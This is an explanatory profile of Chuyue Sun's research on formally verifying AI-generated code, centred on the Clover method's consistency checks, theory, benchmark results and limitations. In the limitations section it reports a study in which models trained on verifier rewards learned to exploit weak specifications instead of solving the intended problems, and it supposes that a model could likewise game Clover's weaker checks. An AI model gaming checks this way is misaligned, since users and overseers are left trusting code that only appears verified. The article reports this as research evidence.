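# Chuyue Sun: Research on Formal Verification of AI-Generated Code

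## Education, collaborators and the move to language models

Chuyue Sun, who also goes by Livia, is a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University. She works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written specification says. Such proofs take a lot of skilled labour, and most of her research tries to get large language models to do some of it. She is best known for Clover (2023), a method that accepts AI-written code only if the code, its formal specification and its plain-English description all agree.

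According to her Stanford University profile page, *Chuyue(Livia) Sun*, Sun entered the doctoral programme in autumn 2022, the same year she finished a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In September 2026 she still described herself as a fourth-year student, but her fourth year would have begun in autumn 2025, so the description may be slightly out of date. She has also interned at Microsoft.

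As of March 2026, every paper on Chuyue Sun's page in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, had at least three other authors. She is listed first on Clover and on two later systems, ClassInvGen and VeriStruct. She is listed further down on the other papers, which matters for how much of each to credit to her.

### What a proof about a program involves

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a function that returns the largest element of an array of integers as its running example. The function's precondition, which must hold before it runs, is that the array has at least one element. Its two postconditions, which must hold when it ends, are that the result is at least as large as every element and that the result is in the array. Without the second postcondition, a function that returns the maximum plus one would pass.

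The code loops through the array and keeps the largest value so far in a variable m. Nobody can run that loop on every possible array, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the elements visited so far. It holds at the start, when m is the first element, and each pass preserves it. Once the loop has visited every element, the postconditions follow. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns these steps into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. If no values can make a step fail, the step is proved.

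Software already does much of the proving. Sun and her co-authors saw writing the specification as the main obstacle, because a trained person had to write conditions that were consistent with each other and captured the function's purpose. A solver can help with consistency, but it has no access to what the programmer meant. Caroline Trippel, a Stanford professor, wrote on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer architecture society, that hardware has the same problem, since writing specifications is slow, error-prone and mostly left to experts.

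### MIT and CryptOpt

As an undergraduate, Sun worked with Adam Chlipala in MIT's Programming Languages and Verification Group. Chlipala also co-authored her earliest listed paper, *CryptOpt*, which is about a compiler for cryptographic code. The first version went online on 19 November 2022, during her first term at Stanford, and the work involved no language models.

Ordinary compilers are poorly suited to cryptographic code. Programmers avoid branches that depend on secret data, so that an attacker learns nothing from watching the code run, and this leaves long stretches of plain arithmetic. Compilers mostly optimize branches and loops, so experts have written the fastest versions by hand in assembly language, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to see.

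The 2023 conference version of *CryptOpt*, by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, splits the job in two. An optimiser starts from any correct assembly program and makes a random change, either swapping an instruction for an equivalent one or altering the order of operations. It then times the new version on the actual processor and keeps it only if it is no slower. Because the optimiser times real runs, it doesn't need a model of the processor, whose inner workings manufacturers only partly document.

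Random search can't be trusted to produce correct code, so a separate checker compares the finished assembly with a program from Fiat Cryptography, an existing framework whose output comes with a correctness proof. The checker runs both programs symbolically, with names in place of numbers, and rewrites the resulting expressions into a common form so that two ways of writing the same sum become identical. The team proved the checker correct in Coq, a proof assistant. A mistake in the search can make the code slower or get it rejected, but it can't get a wrong program accepted, provided that Coq and the team's mathematical description of the processor's instructions are sound.

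The output ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang. These averages cover multiplication and squaring in nine number systems used in cryptography, on ten processors. The team also produced code about 4 per cent faster than the hand-written assembly in Bitcoin's core library. This faster version has no correctness proof, because the starting program came from outside Fiat Cryptography and the checker had nothing to compare it with.

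Sun, affiliated with Stanford, is fifth of the twelve authors on the CryptOpt paper. The first two are Joel Kuepper of the University of Adelaide and Andres Erbsen of MIT. The organisers of PLDI 2023, a major programming-languages conference, named it a Distinguished Paper. Calling CryptOpt her system would overstate her role. Like her later work, it uses an unreliable process to propose code and a stricter one to decide whether to keep it, but any claim that it led her to that work would be a guess. A large difference is that CryptOpt had a trusted program to compare against, which someone who asks a language model for code in English usually lacks.

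### From English to hardware assertions

Sun first published on language models in July 2023, in a short paper with Christopher Hahn and Caroline Trippel on turning plain English into formal checks for circuit designs. It appeared at DAV '23, the first workshop on using deep learning in verification, which Hahn organised with Markus Rabe of Google. In their call for papers, Hahn and Rabe described a lingering belief that neural networks couldn't handle this kind of symbolic reasoning, but said it had begun to shift.

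The tool, nl2sva, produces assertions, which are statements about how a circuit's signals must behave over time. An engineer types a sentence such as "Unless reset, the output signal is assigned to the last input signal". GPT-4 receives the sentence and the circuit's source code, so it can use the right names for modules and wires. It returns an assertion and a translation of each fragment of the sentence, which the engineer can inspect and correct. A model checker then searches the circuit's possible behaviours for one that violates the assertion, and the engineer receives the result.

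The paper was preliminary. In a discussion on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, Raúl Camposano counted two toy circuits with one correct assertion each, and Paul Cunningham of the chip-design software company Cadence noted that there were no results. Cunningham also mentioned a success rate of 31 out of 36, but that figure comes from nl2spec, an earlier tool that Sun did not co-author. Hahn, Trippel, Matthias Cosler, Daniel Mendoza and Frederik Schmitt created it to translate English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, next or eventually. On 36 deliberately hard sentences, nl2spec got 21 right unaided and 31 when a person corrected fragments of the translation, compared with 2 for earlier work.

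One of Trippel's examples, "a holds until b holds or always a holds", has two readings depending on where the brackets go. Even a better model can't tell from the sentence alone which reading is intended. A model checker can establish that a circuit obeys an assertion, but the assertion may still be a mistranslation of the English. In nl2sva, a person had to catch such errors. Clover, three months later, was an attempt to automate the comparison with the English as well.

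### Barrett, Sheng, Padon and the funders

Clark Barrett, Sun's doctoral adviser, is a co-author on most of her Stanford papers. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, associates him with cvc5, an SMT solver, and with CSLib, a library of formalised computer science for the programming language and proof assistant Lean. In June 2026, Lean (2026) listed him on CSLib's steering committee as affiliated with Stanford and Amazon. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, he founded the company &Truth in early 2026 with Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and Chris Hsu, a former investment executive. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reported that the company launched publicly on 29 October with plans to build on Lean and CSLib to check code in many languages and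 produce proofs that outsiders can inspect.

Ying Sheng contributed equally with Sun to *Clover*. She was then another of Barrett's doctoral students and, according to her biography on the *Clover* talk page, a core member of LMSYS Org, the group behind the Vicuna language model and the Chatbot Arena rankings. Oded Padon, the remaining author, was at VMware Research.

An Amazon Research Award and Stanford's Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur) paid for part of the Clover work. CryptOpt had many more funders. In the project notes, its team thanked the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the National Science Foundation, the Australian Research Council and several companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Intel.

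### SGLang and Pantograph

*SGLang* (2023) is a system for running programs that call a language model many times. Programmers write the calls in a small language that can run several of them in parallel. Its runtime reuses what the model has already computed for text that several calls share, and speeds up output that must follow a fixed format. On a range of tasks, the authors measured up to 6.4 times the throughput of the best existing systems. Sun was fifth of twelve authors on the 2023 preprint and fourth on the 2024 NeurIPS version. Lianmin Zheng is listed first on both, and Sheng last. SGLang doesn't involve proofs, but it would suit a checker like Clover, which queries a model repeatedly about every program.

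*Pantograph* (2024) is closer to her main subject. It is an interface between machine-learning models and Lean 4. Programs can use it to search for proofs with methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many paths and spends more time on the promising ones. They can also use it to fill in the gaps in a rough proof sketch, which the authors tried with language models. Leni Aniva is the first author and Sun is the second of five.

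### The case for proofs in benchmarks

All five Pantograph authors also co-wrote a 2026 position paper, *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, with Sun listed fifth of seven. In it, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues propose that the standard AI coding benchmarks include tasks where the model must also prove its code correct. Part of their argument is that a program that fails on a fraction ε of inputs passes k randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − ε)^k. If a bug affects one input in ten thousand, a thousand tests miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

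Their experiment is less decisive than the arithmetic. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 small programming tasks in Lean and ran each answer through its tests. The same model then had up to 50 attempts to prove its code correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. On the 189 tasks of a benchmark called Verina, Claude proved 29 of its programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 35. Another 113 of Claude's programs and 101 of GPT-5.1's passed every test but were proved neither correct nor wrong. On a harder benchmark, VeriBench, each model completed only one proof in 153 tasks.

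None of the programs that passed the tests was proved wrong, and the authors concede that most of the undecided ones are probably fine. They measured how often a model can prove its own code correct with a limit of 4,096 tokens per call, which is tight for a proof. The figures are probably also out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross, one of Sun's co-authors on CryptOpt, worked on that project.

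The position paper's better evidence is six real bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from problems in public code repositories. One was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function meant to list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no element in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself. The two are the same when the input is already sorted, and the repository's tests passed. A short Lean specification distinguishes the broken version from the repaired one. The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines, but the authors picked them from about twenty attempts and wrote each one already knowing what the bug was.

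They answer the worry about cost by pointing out that experts can write and review a benchmark's specifications once, and the same specifications can be reused for every later model. Clover was built for ordinary code written on request, which has no expert to review its specifications.

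## How Clover checks AI-written code

When Sun and colleagues wrote the Clover paper, they saw no trustworthy way to establish that AI-generated code was correct, and they thought that producing much more of it could end in catastrophe. In a blog post, they said a bug would be costly or dangerous in medical software, financial systems and autonomous vehicles. They also warned that attackers could use security holes in generated code to steal data.

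The usual safeguard was expert review, but experts can only read so much code, and programmers may not review it carefully either. The Clover paper cited evidence that people with AI assistants wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. It argued that if software could produce specifications as well as check proofs, generated code might even become more reliable than code written by people. The paper described Clover as a first step toward that long-term hope.

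Two years later, in *VeriStruct*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the argument again, this time starting with attackers. They wrote that AI makes it easier to find and exploit vulnerabilities, while programmers who rely on it risk producing "mountains of buggy, insecure code". The first concern applies even if AI code is no worse than human code. If attackers can search any program with little effort, old bugs in human code become more dangerous too, and the authors recommend verifying both AI-written and human-written code.

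### Two phases and a hypothesis

Clover has a generation phase and a verification phase. The generation phase must produce code, annotations (the function's preconditions and postconditions) and a docstring (its plain-English description). Any process can produce these parts, and a person could write some of them. The authors asked GPT-4 for code from annotations, for annotations from code, and for both from English. The verification phase doesn't depend on where the parts came from, so a better generator can replace an older one without any change to the checker.

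The verification phase runs six checks, comparing each pair of components in both directions. Sun and coauthors hypothesize that if all six pass, the code satisfies its annotations, the annotations capture everything the code does, and both match the docstring.

Consistency is easier to test than correctness, but three components can agree and all be wrong. Barrett's group faced the same problem again when it translated Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English and into logic once more. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) treats agreement between the two logical versions as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, since both may contain the same misreading.

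The method also requires each component to be precise enough to determine a single result for every input. "Return the position of the largest element" fails this condition because the largest value may occur twice. Two correct programs could then return different positions, and Clover would treat them as inconsistent.

### The six checks

Clover runs the checks in the order below and rejects the program at the first failure.

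| Check | GPT-4 receives | GPT-4 rebuilds | Test for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | nothing | nothing | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
| anno-complete | annotations | code | Old and new code give the same outputs on test inputs |
| doc2code | docstring | code | Old and new code give the same outputs on test inputs |
| code2doc | code | docstring | GPT-4 judges the two docstrings equivalent |
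| doc2anno | docstring | annotations | Dafny proves the two sets of annotations equivalent |
| anno2doc | annotations | docstring | GPT-4 judges the two docstrings equivalent |

Anno-sound is ordinary formal verification. The other five are reconstruction tests, in which GPT-4 rebuilds one component from another without access to the original, and Clover compares the result with the original. If the starting component lacks a necessary detail, GPT-4 has to guess it, and a wrong guess should show up in the comparison.

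The comparisons differ a lot in strength. For annotations, Dafny tries to prove that the old and new preconditions are true in exactly the same cases, and then that the same holds for the postconditions whenever the preconditions are true. A successful proof shows that the annotations are equivalent, but a failed attempt may only mean that Dafny couldn't find a proof. For example, Dafny failed to prove equivalence for a function that tests whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, where GPT-4 had written a correct postcondition in a different form from the original.

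Clover compares two versions of the code by running both on a fixed set of inputs, so it misses any difference that those inputs don't expose. Its check for docstrings is weaker still. It asks GPT-4 to answer yes or no to whether the two docstrings describe exactly the same behaviour. Clover does this in a new call, so that the context doesn't include the exchange in which GPT-4 wrote one of them.

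Clover checks a docstring against the annotations by rebuilding the docstring from the annotations and comparing the two versions, rather than by showing GPT-4 the docstring and annotations and asking whether they match. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *claimcheck*, using newer models and 362 Dafny examples, most of them from Clover's test set. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. This method's average success rate across faithful and unfaithful specifications was 93.1 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for a single model that saw both sides and had the same hints about what to look for. When the translating model could also see the requirement, the rate fell to 90.1 per cent, largely because the tool missed more of the faulty specifications.

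This is decent evidence for Clover's blind reconstruction, though it may not remain so for long. The same team tested a variant in which the judge was also given the specification. With their strongest judge, this variant did no better than the single model with hints.

### Retries and repeats

GPT-4 often got Dafny's syntax wrong, partly because it used rules that the language had since dropped. When rebuilt code doesn't compile, Clover returns the compiler's error messages and lets GPT-4 try again, up to three attempts in all. It does the same for rebuilt annotations, which it compiles with an empty function body. Clover stops the attempts as soon as a version compiles, whether or not it matches the original, so the feedback helps GPT-4 with syntax without revealing the original.

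Docstrings have no syntax to repair. GPT-4 writes three of them in one session, and the check passes if any one matches.

Clover runs each check from scratch k times, and one successful run is enough to pass. "Clover: Closed-Loop Verifiable Code Generation" reports results for k = 1 and k = 10. A larger k gives a correct program more chances to pass despite a bad reconstruction, but it also gives an incorrect program more chances to match by chance.

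### The maxArray example

The function maxArray, which finds the largest element of an array, passes all six checks. Dafny verifies the annotated code directly, which completes the anno-sound check.

For the anno-complete check, GPT-4 receives the annotations under the function name "foo", since the real name would reveal the function's purpose. Its first attempt is correct, but its loop starts at the first element and needlessly compares it with itself, while the original's starts at the second.

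Clover then runs both versions on five arrays: the numbers 1 to 5, the numbers −1 to −5, three zeros, the pair 5 and 10, and 99 alone. The outputs agree, so the check passes. However, the largest value is always at one end of the array, so a function that returned the larger of the first and last elements would also pass. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imprecise but reports that it was adequate for programs this simple.

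The docstring is "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a." For doc2anno, GPT-4 turns it into a precondition and two postconditions. The precondition requires the array's length to be greater than 0 instead of the original "at least 1", and the postconditions match the original pair in slightly different notation. Dafny proves the two sets of annotations equivalent. For anno2doc, GPT-4 turns the original annotations into a longer description of m as the maximum, at least as large as every element and present in the array. A separate call accepts this as equivalent to the shorter docstring.

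In code2doc, Clover inserts the precondition into the code as an assertion before GPT-4 describes it, because the body of maxArray doesn't show that the array must be non-empty. The body also includes the loop invariants, since Clover counts everything inside the function as code. The invariants make the task easier, because for maxArray they are almost the same as the postconditions. In doc2code, GPT-4 writes the function from the docstring, and Clover compares it with the original on the same five arrays.

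### A true postcondition that is too weak

If someone deletes the postcondition that the result is in the array, the annotations also permit the maximum plus one. The code still satisfies the remaining postcondition, so Dafny proves it and anno-sound passes.

Doc2anno catches the error. GPT-4 writes both postconditions from the docstring, and Dafny must then prove that the pair is equivalent to the single weak postcondition. No such proof exists, because a result one greater than the maximum satisfies the weak postcondition but violates the pair.

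Anno-complete may also catch the error, but only if GPT-4 writes code that satisfies the incomplete annotation without computing the maximum. GPT-4 may instead guess the function's purpose and write correct code, as it did with other incomplete annotations. *AfterVibe* (2026) applies the same idea to English specifications. It describes a system that recovers them from conversations with a coding assistant and counts one as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it.

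Sun and coauthors also tested a version of maxArray whose annotations they had altered in a way that Dafny would still accept. Both anno-complete and doc2anno rejected it, with one run and with ten. Anno2doc accepted it, and GPT-4 often overlooked missing details when comparing docstrings. Code2doc and doc2code also accepted it, as they should have, because neither uses the postconditions.

Clover also flagged two functions with such errors in MBPP-DFY-50, an existing collection of human-written Dafny programs. The first is meant to report whether one list occurs inside another. Its postcondition amounts to "if the list occurs, then true", with the constant "true" where the function's result should be, so it holds whatever the function returns. In the listing that Sun and colleagues print, the code sets its result to false just before it ends. It therefore returns false for every input, and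 the postcondition does not rule this out. The second function tests for perfect squares, and its postconditions would also hold for a program that always returned false.

Models make the same mistake. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several models write specifications and proofs for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Only 42.3 per cent of the files that Verus accepted also passed checks for vacuous conditions, behaviour on test inputs and equivalence to a reference specification. Some of the others may be fine, since a failed equivalence proof doesn't establish a real difference. The test inputs alone ruled out 23.6 per cent, and those failures are stronger evidence of real errors.

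*VerusEval* gives an example similar to maxArray. A function should return a shortest list from a collection, but the generated postcondition specifies only the result's length and doesn't require the result to come from the collection. *VerusEval* could expose this error because its benchmark already had a reference specification. Clover has no reference specification, so doc2anno uses GPT-4's interpretation of the docstring instead.

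### Why a reconstruction test should work

Sun and colleagues published *Clover* in the proceedings of the first International Symposium on AI Verification, held in Montreal in July 2024. They put the theory in an appendix of the longer online version, where they analyse one reconstruction test at a time and state what properties the language model must have for the test to work.

In the doc2anno test, GPT-4 is given a docstring x and produces annotations y′ with probability M(x, y′). The authors call M the transfer model, and it includes the retries with Dafny's feedback. Differently written annotations can mean the same thing, so the authors group equivalent ones together. They assume that for every docstring one group is more likely than any other, and they write this group, the model's most likely reading of the docstring, as f(x). The test draws one y′ and accepts if it is equivalent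 to y, the annotations that came with the program. To keep the analysis simple, the authors assume that the equivalence check never makes a mistake.

The first assumption, consistency alignment, is that the most likely reading is usually the right one. If x and y are consistent, y belongs to f(x) with probability c₁, which should be close to 1. If they are inconsistent, that probability is c₀, which should be close to 0.

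The other assumption is concentration. When y is consistent with x and belongs to f(x), the probability is at least p_c that the model produces some member of f(x) at least a fraction l of the time. When y is inconsistent with x and lies outside f(x), the probability is at least p_c that every rival reading has a probability of at most u. p_c should be close to 1 and u negligible, but l can be as low as 30 per cent.

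Clover can catch faulty programs even if GPT-4 fails most of the time, provided that GPT-4's failures are scattered over many different wrong answers. A faulty program gets through only if GPT-4 repeats the program's mistake. This assumption about scattered failures is easier to believe when the mistake came from another source than when GPT-4 wrote the faulty program.

Theorem 3 turns the assumptions into two bounds for a single try:

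- The test accepts a consistent pair with probability at least l · p_c · c₁.
- The test accepts an inconsistent pair with probability at most u · p_c · (1 − c₀) + (1 − p_c)(1 − c₀) + c₀.

The first bound is the probability that y is in the most likely reading, times the probability that concentration holds, times the probability that the model then produces that reading. The second bound adds the probabilities of the ways an inconsistent pair could pass. With probability c₀, the wrong y is the model's most likely reading. Otherwise, concentration fails with probability at most 1 − p_c. As a worst case, the proof counts both as certain acceptance. In the remaining cases, the pair passes only if the model produces the wrong y by chance, which has probability at most u.

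The authors didn't measure these quantities separately, so this example uses invented values of l = 0.3, p_c = 0.95, c₁ = 0.95 and c₀ = 0.01. The ten-try figures extend the cases in the proof to ten independent tries, at least one of which must succeed. For a consistent pair, the bound becomes p_c · c₁ · (1 − (1 − l)^10). For an inconsistent pair, 1 − (1 − u)^10 replaces u.

| Invented example | One try | Ten tries |
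|---|---|---|
| Consistent pair: chance of acceptance at least | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Inconsistent pair, u = 0.01: chance of acceptance at most | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Inconsistent pair, u = 0.1: chance of acceptance at most | 0.15 | 0.67 |

With u = 0.01, repetition is worthwhile. It more than triples the guaranteed acceptance rate for consistent pairs and raises the limit on wrong acceptances by about 0.08. Most of the original 0.07 limit comes from the chance that concentration fails. The bound already assumes acceptance in that case, so more tries can't increase that part. With u = 0.1, repetition is not worthwhile, because ten tries give the model many chances to reproduce the error. The Clover paper concedes that u might not be negligible in practice.

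The theorem doesn't cover the full set of six checks, because the checks aren't independent. Multiplying the rates at which correct programs passed each check gives 0.59, but 0.75 of the programs passed all six in a single run. Easy programs tended to pass everything. This dependence helps correct programs, but it could be dangerous with incorrect ones. If an incorrect program that passes one check is more likely to pass the next, multiplying the rates would underestimate how often Clover accepts incorrect programs.

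A weaker bound holds even if the six checks aren't independent, because a faulty program can't pass all six more often than it passes the hardest one. A single check that rarely accepts a mismatch therefore limits how often Clover accepts faulty programs.

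## What the Clover experiments found and where the method can fail

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on CloverBench, a set of 60 short Dafny programs they wrote for it. The programs are textbook exercises such as binary search, bubble sort and swapping two variables. Each is a single function with no helper functions and meets Clover's requirement for precision.

Each program has one correct version and four incorrect ones:

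- The docstring is wrong, but the code and annotations are the originals.
- The annotations are too weak, but the code and docstring are the originals.
- The annotations and docstring are both too weak, though they still match each other.
- The code and annotations are wrong but match each other, and the docstring is the original.

The 240 incorrect programs contain changes chosen so that Dafny can't detect them. The code in each program still satisfies its annotations, so a checker that relied on Dafny alone would accept all 240.

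### Results with GPT-4

The experiments used GPT-4, so the results reflect what a 2023 model could do. With one run of each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs. With up to ten runs, it accepted 52, or 87 per cent. It accepted none of the incorrect programs in either setting. Most of the rejected correct programs failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny when it rebuilt the code or annotations, and better models should make this mistake less often.

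In a separate experiment, GPT-4 wrote both code and annotations from the docstring alone. It succeeded on the first try for 24 of the 60 programs. With 20 tries per program, it produced at least one correct answer for 41, and Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those. Without a checker, someone would have to read up to 20 answers per program to find a correct one.

This experiment is also a useful test for false positives, meaning incorrect programs that Clover accepts, because the mistakes were GPT-4's own and it might have repeated them during the checks. The counts in the appendix add up to 548 correct answers and 652 incorrect ones out of GPT-4's 1,200. Clover accepted 490 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. However, it isn't clear from these counts how many of the incorrect answers Dafny would have rejected anyway, and it could be most of them.

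Sun and colleagues also tested Clover on 41 correct programs in Verus, the verifier for Rust. Clover accepted 32 with one run and 36 with ten, and the remaining five all failed the doc2anno check. They reported no results for incorrect Verus programs, so this trial does not measure false positives. When they replaced GPT-4 with CodeLlama-34b, an open model, Clover accepted only 2 of the 60 correct Dafny programs. CodeLlama could describe annotations in English fairly well but rarely write Dafny.

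### Which checks caught the incorrect programs

The table shows how many of the 60 programs in each group failed each check, with up to ten runs. It leaves out anno-sound, which every program passed.

| Check | Wrong docstring | Weak annotations | Weak annotations and docstring | Wrong code and annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anno-complete | 3 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| doc2anno | 54 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
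| anno2doc | 34 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
| code2doc | 54 | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| doc2code | 37 | 4 | 18 | 55 |

Doc2anno was the most effective check. It caught every program that paired faulty annotations with the original docstring, probably because it compares annotations by proof rather than by GPT-4's judgement. No single check caught all the programs in the other two groups, so Clover needed a combination of checks.

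Some of these rejections were mistakes, because doc2anno rejected 30 of the 60 pairs in which the annotations and docstring were both too weak but still matched each other. Part of Clover's perfect score on this group may come from GPT-4 or Dafny failing on pairs that should have passed. A better model would make fewer such errors, and Clover would depend more on its other checks to catch these programs.

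Correct programs passed all six checks more often than they would if the checks were independent, but the group with weak annotations and docstrings did so less often. Multiplying that group's pass rates predicts that three or four of the 60 would pass all six, but none did. If the checks were independent, that would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. The checks may have caught different programs, or the result may be due to chance.

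### Errors in human-written programs

Sun and colleagues created CloverBench themselves, so they also tested Clover on MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Clover couldn't handle 17 of them, because 15 needed helper functions or predicates and two had docstrings that were too vague. Of the other 33, Clover accepted 24 and rejected 9. Sun and colleagues then inspected all 33 and found that the 24 were correct, as were 3 of the rejected programs. Clover had thus accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs, or 89 per cent, and none of the 6 faulty ones.

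The six faults vary in seriousness. Two are weak postconditions, in the sublist and perfect-square functions. In the other four, the precondition contradicts the docstring. For example, a function that tests whether an array is sorted should work on empty arrays according to its docstring, but its precondition excludes them. Only the sublist function returns wrong answers on inputs its precondition allows.

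Other researchers have found more errors in the larger collection of 153 programs that includes these 50. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, took known inputs and outputs and had Dafny prove that the postconditions allowed each output. He then altered the output and checked whether the proof failed, as it should. One function should return the elements that two arrays share. Dafny still accepted the output after he removed a shared element, because the postcondition only required every returned element to be in both arrays. The collection's creators had labelled this specification strong, along with at least two others that he found too weak.

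Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) reported in *VeriEquivBench* errors or ambiguities in another 18 per cent of the collection's specifications. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications from their Verus benchmark and judged 36 probably defective. Expert-written specifications are evidently not a safe standard, which is a point in favour of a method like Clover that doesn't need them.

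### What zero false positives can establish

If Clover wrongly accepts a fraction r of incorrect programs, the chance of seeing no false positives among n independent incorrect programs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on r at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is about 5 per cent for one group of 60 programs, 1.2 per cent for all 240, and 39 per cent for the six faulty programs in MBPP-DFY-50. The 1.2 per cent is optimistic because the 240 programs are four variations on the same 60, so they are not independent.

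How much Clover's mistaken acceptances matter depends on what share of the programs it receives are incorrect. Suppose it accepts 1.2 per cent of incorrect programs and 87 per cent of correct ones. If half the programs it receives are incorrect, about 1.4 per cent of those it accepts will be incorrect. If nine in ten are incorrect, the figure is about 11 per cent.

Sun and colleagues argue that their incorrect programs are harder to reject than natural ones, since all of them pass Dafny. That seems right for accidental errors, but nobody had optimised these programs to pass the other five checks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for Dafny programs that passed verification. Their measured success rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but they had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended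 problems. A model trained to pass Clover might similarly learn to exploit its weaker checks, and the CloverBench results don't show how often it would succeed.

Sun and colleagues changed how they described the method. In their blog post on an earlier version, which had three incorrect variants per program, they wrote that Clover "reduces correctness checking to the more accessible problem of consistency checking". The final abstract instead calls it "a strong filter for incorrect code", although the paper's conclusion keeps the older claim. "Filter" fits the evidence better because a filter can be useful even if it sometimes fails, whereas "reduces" suggests that a consistent program must be correct.

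### Limitations and the authors' replies

Clover's most basic limitation is that it accepts a program if the code, annotations and docstring all overlook the same edge case. Sun and colleagues expect this to be rare, because language models are trained on human writing and should usually interpret a task as people do. They report that it never happened in their experiments.

But they had little chance to see it in their experiments. CloverBench excludes programs with changes to all three components, and in the generation experiment GPT-4 started from docstrings they had already checked by hand. They concede that a complete version of Clover may need further breakthroughs, human involvement or both.

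Another weakness was that GPT-4 compared docstrings too leniently. With ten runs, anno2doc accepted 47 of the 60 programs with weak annotations. The Clover paper says that the stricter comparisons of code and annotations kept incorrect programs out, and that better docstring comparison is a priority for future work.

Newer models have already improved it. Amster and colleagues' blind translation into English caught 94.5 per cent of the incorrect programs in three of Clover's four categories, compared with between 60 and 67 per cent for a single run of anno2doc with GPT-4. (The GPT-4 figure is a range because the Clover paper prints a count and a percentage that disagree.) The newer tool also rejected about 5 per cent of the original, correct programs, while GPT-4 rejected none.

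Amster and colleagues also pointed out that a checker can score well on this kind of benchmark just by detecting that someone has edited a specification. They therefore added 118 rewrites of CloverBench specifications that Dafny had proved equivalent to the originals. Their tool wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of these.

Translating back into English has limits even with a good model. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cites evidence from other fields that a round trip can succeed even when the first translation was wrong. Its method compares the two sides clause by clause in both directions, with the surrounding code as context. When a round trip fails, a model in Amrollahi and colleagues' system examines every stage, identifies the one that changed the meaning and explains what to repair, rather than only rejecting the result.

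Clover's comparison of code on five inputs is approximate too, and for harder programs the paper suggests automated test generation or full equivalence proofs. Wang and colleagues found that, of the generated specifications that passed their input-output tests, Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent equivalent to the reference.

Zeng and colleagues replaced Clover's sampled completeness test with a proof. They have Dafny assume an arbitrary output that satisfies the postconditions, then try to prove that it equals the code's output. If a function returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a, the proof fails because many other outputs also satisfy the postcondition. A successful proof covers every input but doesn't show that the code does what the user wanted, so they kept a Clover-style comparison with the English description. The test is also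 hard to pass, and it confirmed only about 7 per cent of the detailed specifications they generated from LeetCode programming problems.

Another worry is that GPT-4 may have seen similar programs in training. Sun and coauthors wrote the examples themselves, in a language with little public code, and hid the function names. Even so, GPT-4 sometimes wrote correct code from incomplete descriptions, which may explain why anno-complete caught only 16 of the 60 programs with weak annotations. They planned to add harder examples to reduce the problem, but later models may have seen CloverBench, which is public.

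Finally, Clover handled only single functions, though Sun and colleagues said they planned to support helper functions. Results on such short programs may not carry over to longer ones. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.81 per cent of CloverBench but none of their own more complex problems, even with four attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better.

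### DafnyBench

Sun also worked on *DafnyBench*, a set of 782 Dafny programs that are on average longer and more complex than Clover's. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) took 556 from GitHub and the rest from CloverBench and the collection that includes MBPP-DFY-50. They removed the loop invariants and other hints that help Dafny complete a proof, and asked models to put them back. Each model had up to ten attempts, received Dafny's error messages after each failure, and could not change the preconditions or postconditions. The benchmark therefore measures how well models write proofs, not whether the specifications are right.

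Claude 3 Opus did best, with 67.8 per cent. Dafny could prove 26.9 per cent of the programs without hints, so Claude succeeded on at least 56 per cent of the others. Loughridge and colleagues also remarked that some of CloverBench's specifications repeat the code. Proving that code satisfies a copy of itself establishes little. Such a specification also makes the code easy to rebuild, so these programs may have raised Clover's acceptance rate.

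Scores rose quickly. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the original prompts in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89 per cent, and at least one of their models solved 96 per cent. But when they inspected a small sample of solved tasks from their own new benchmark, about 9 per cent still had specifications that were too weak.

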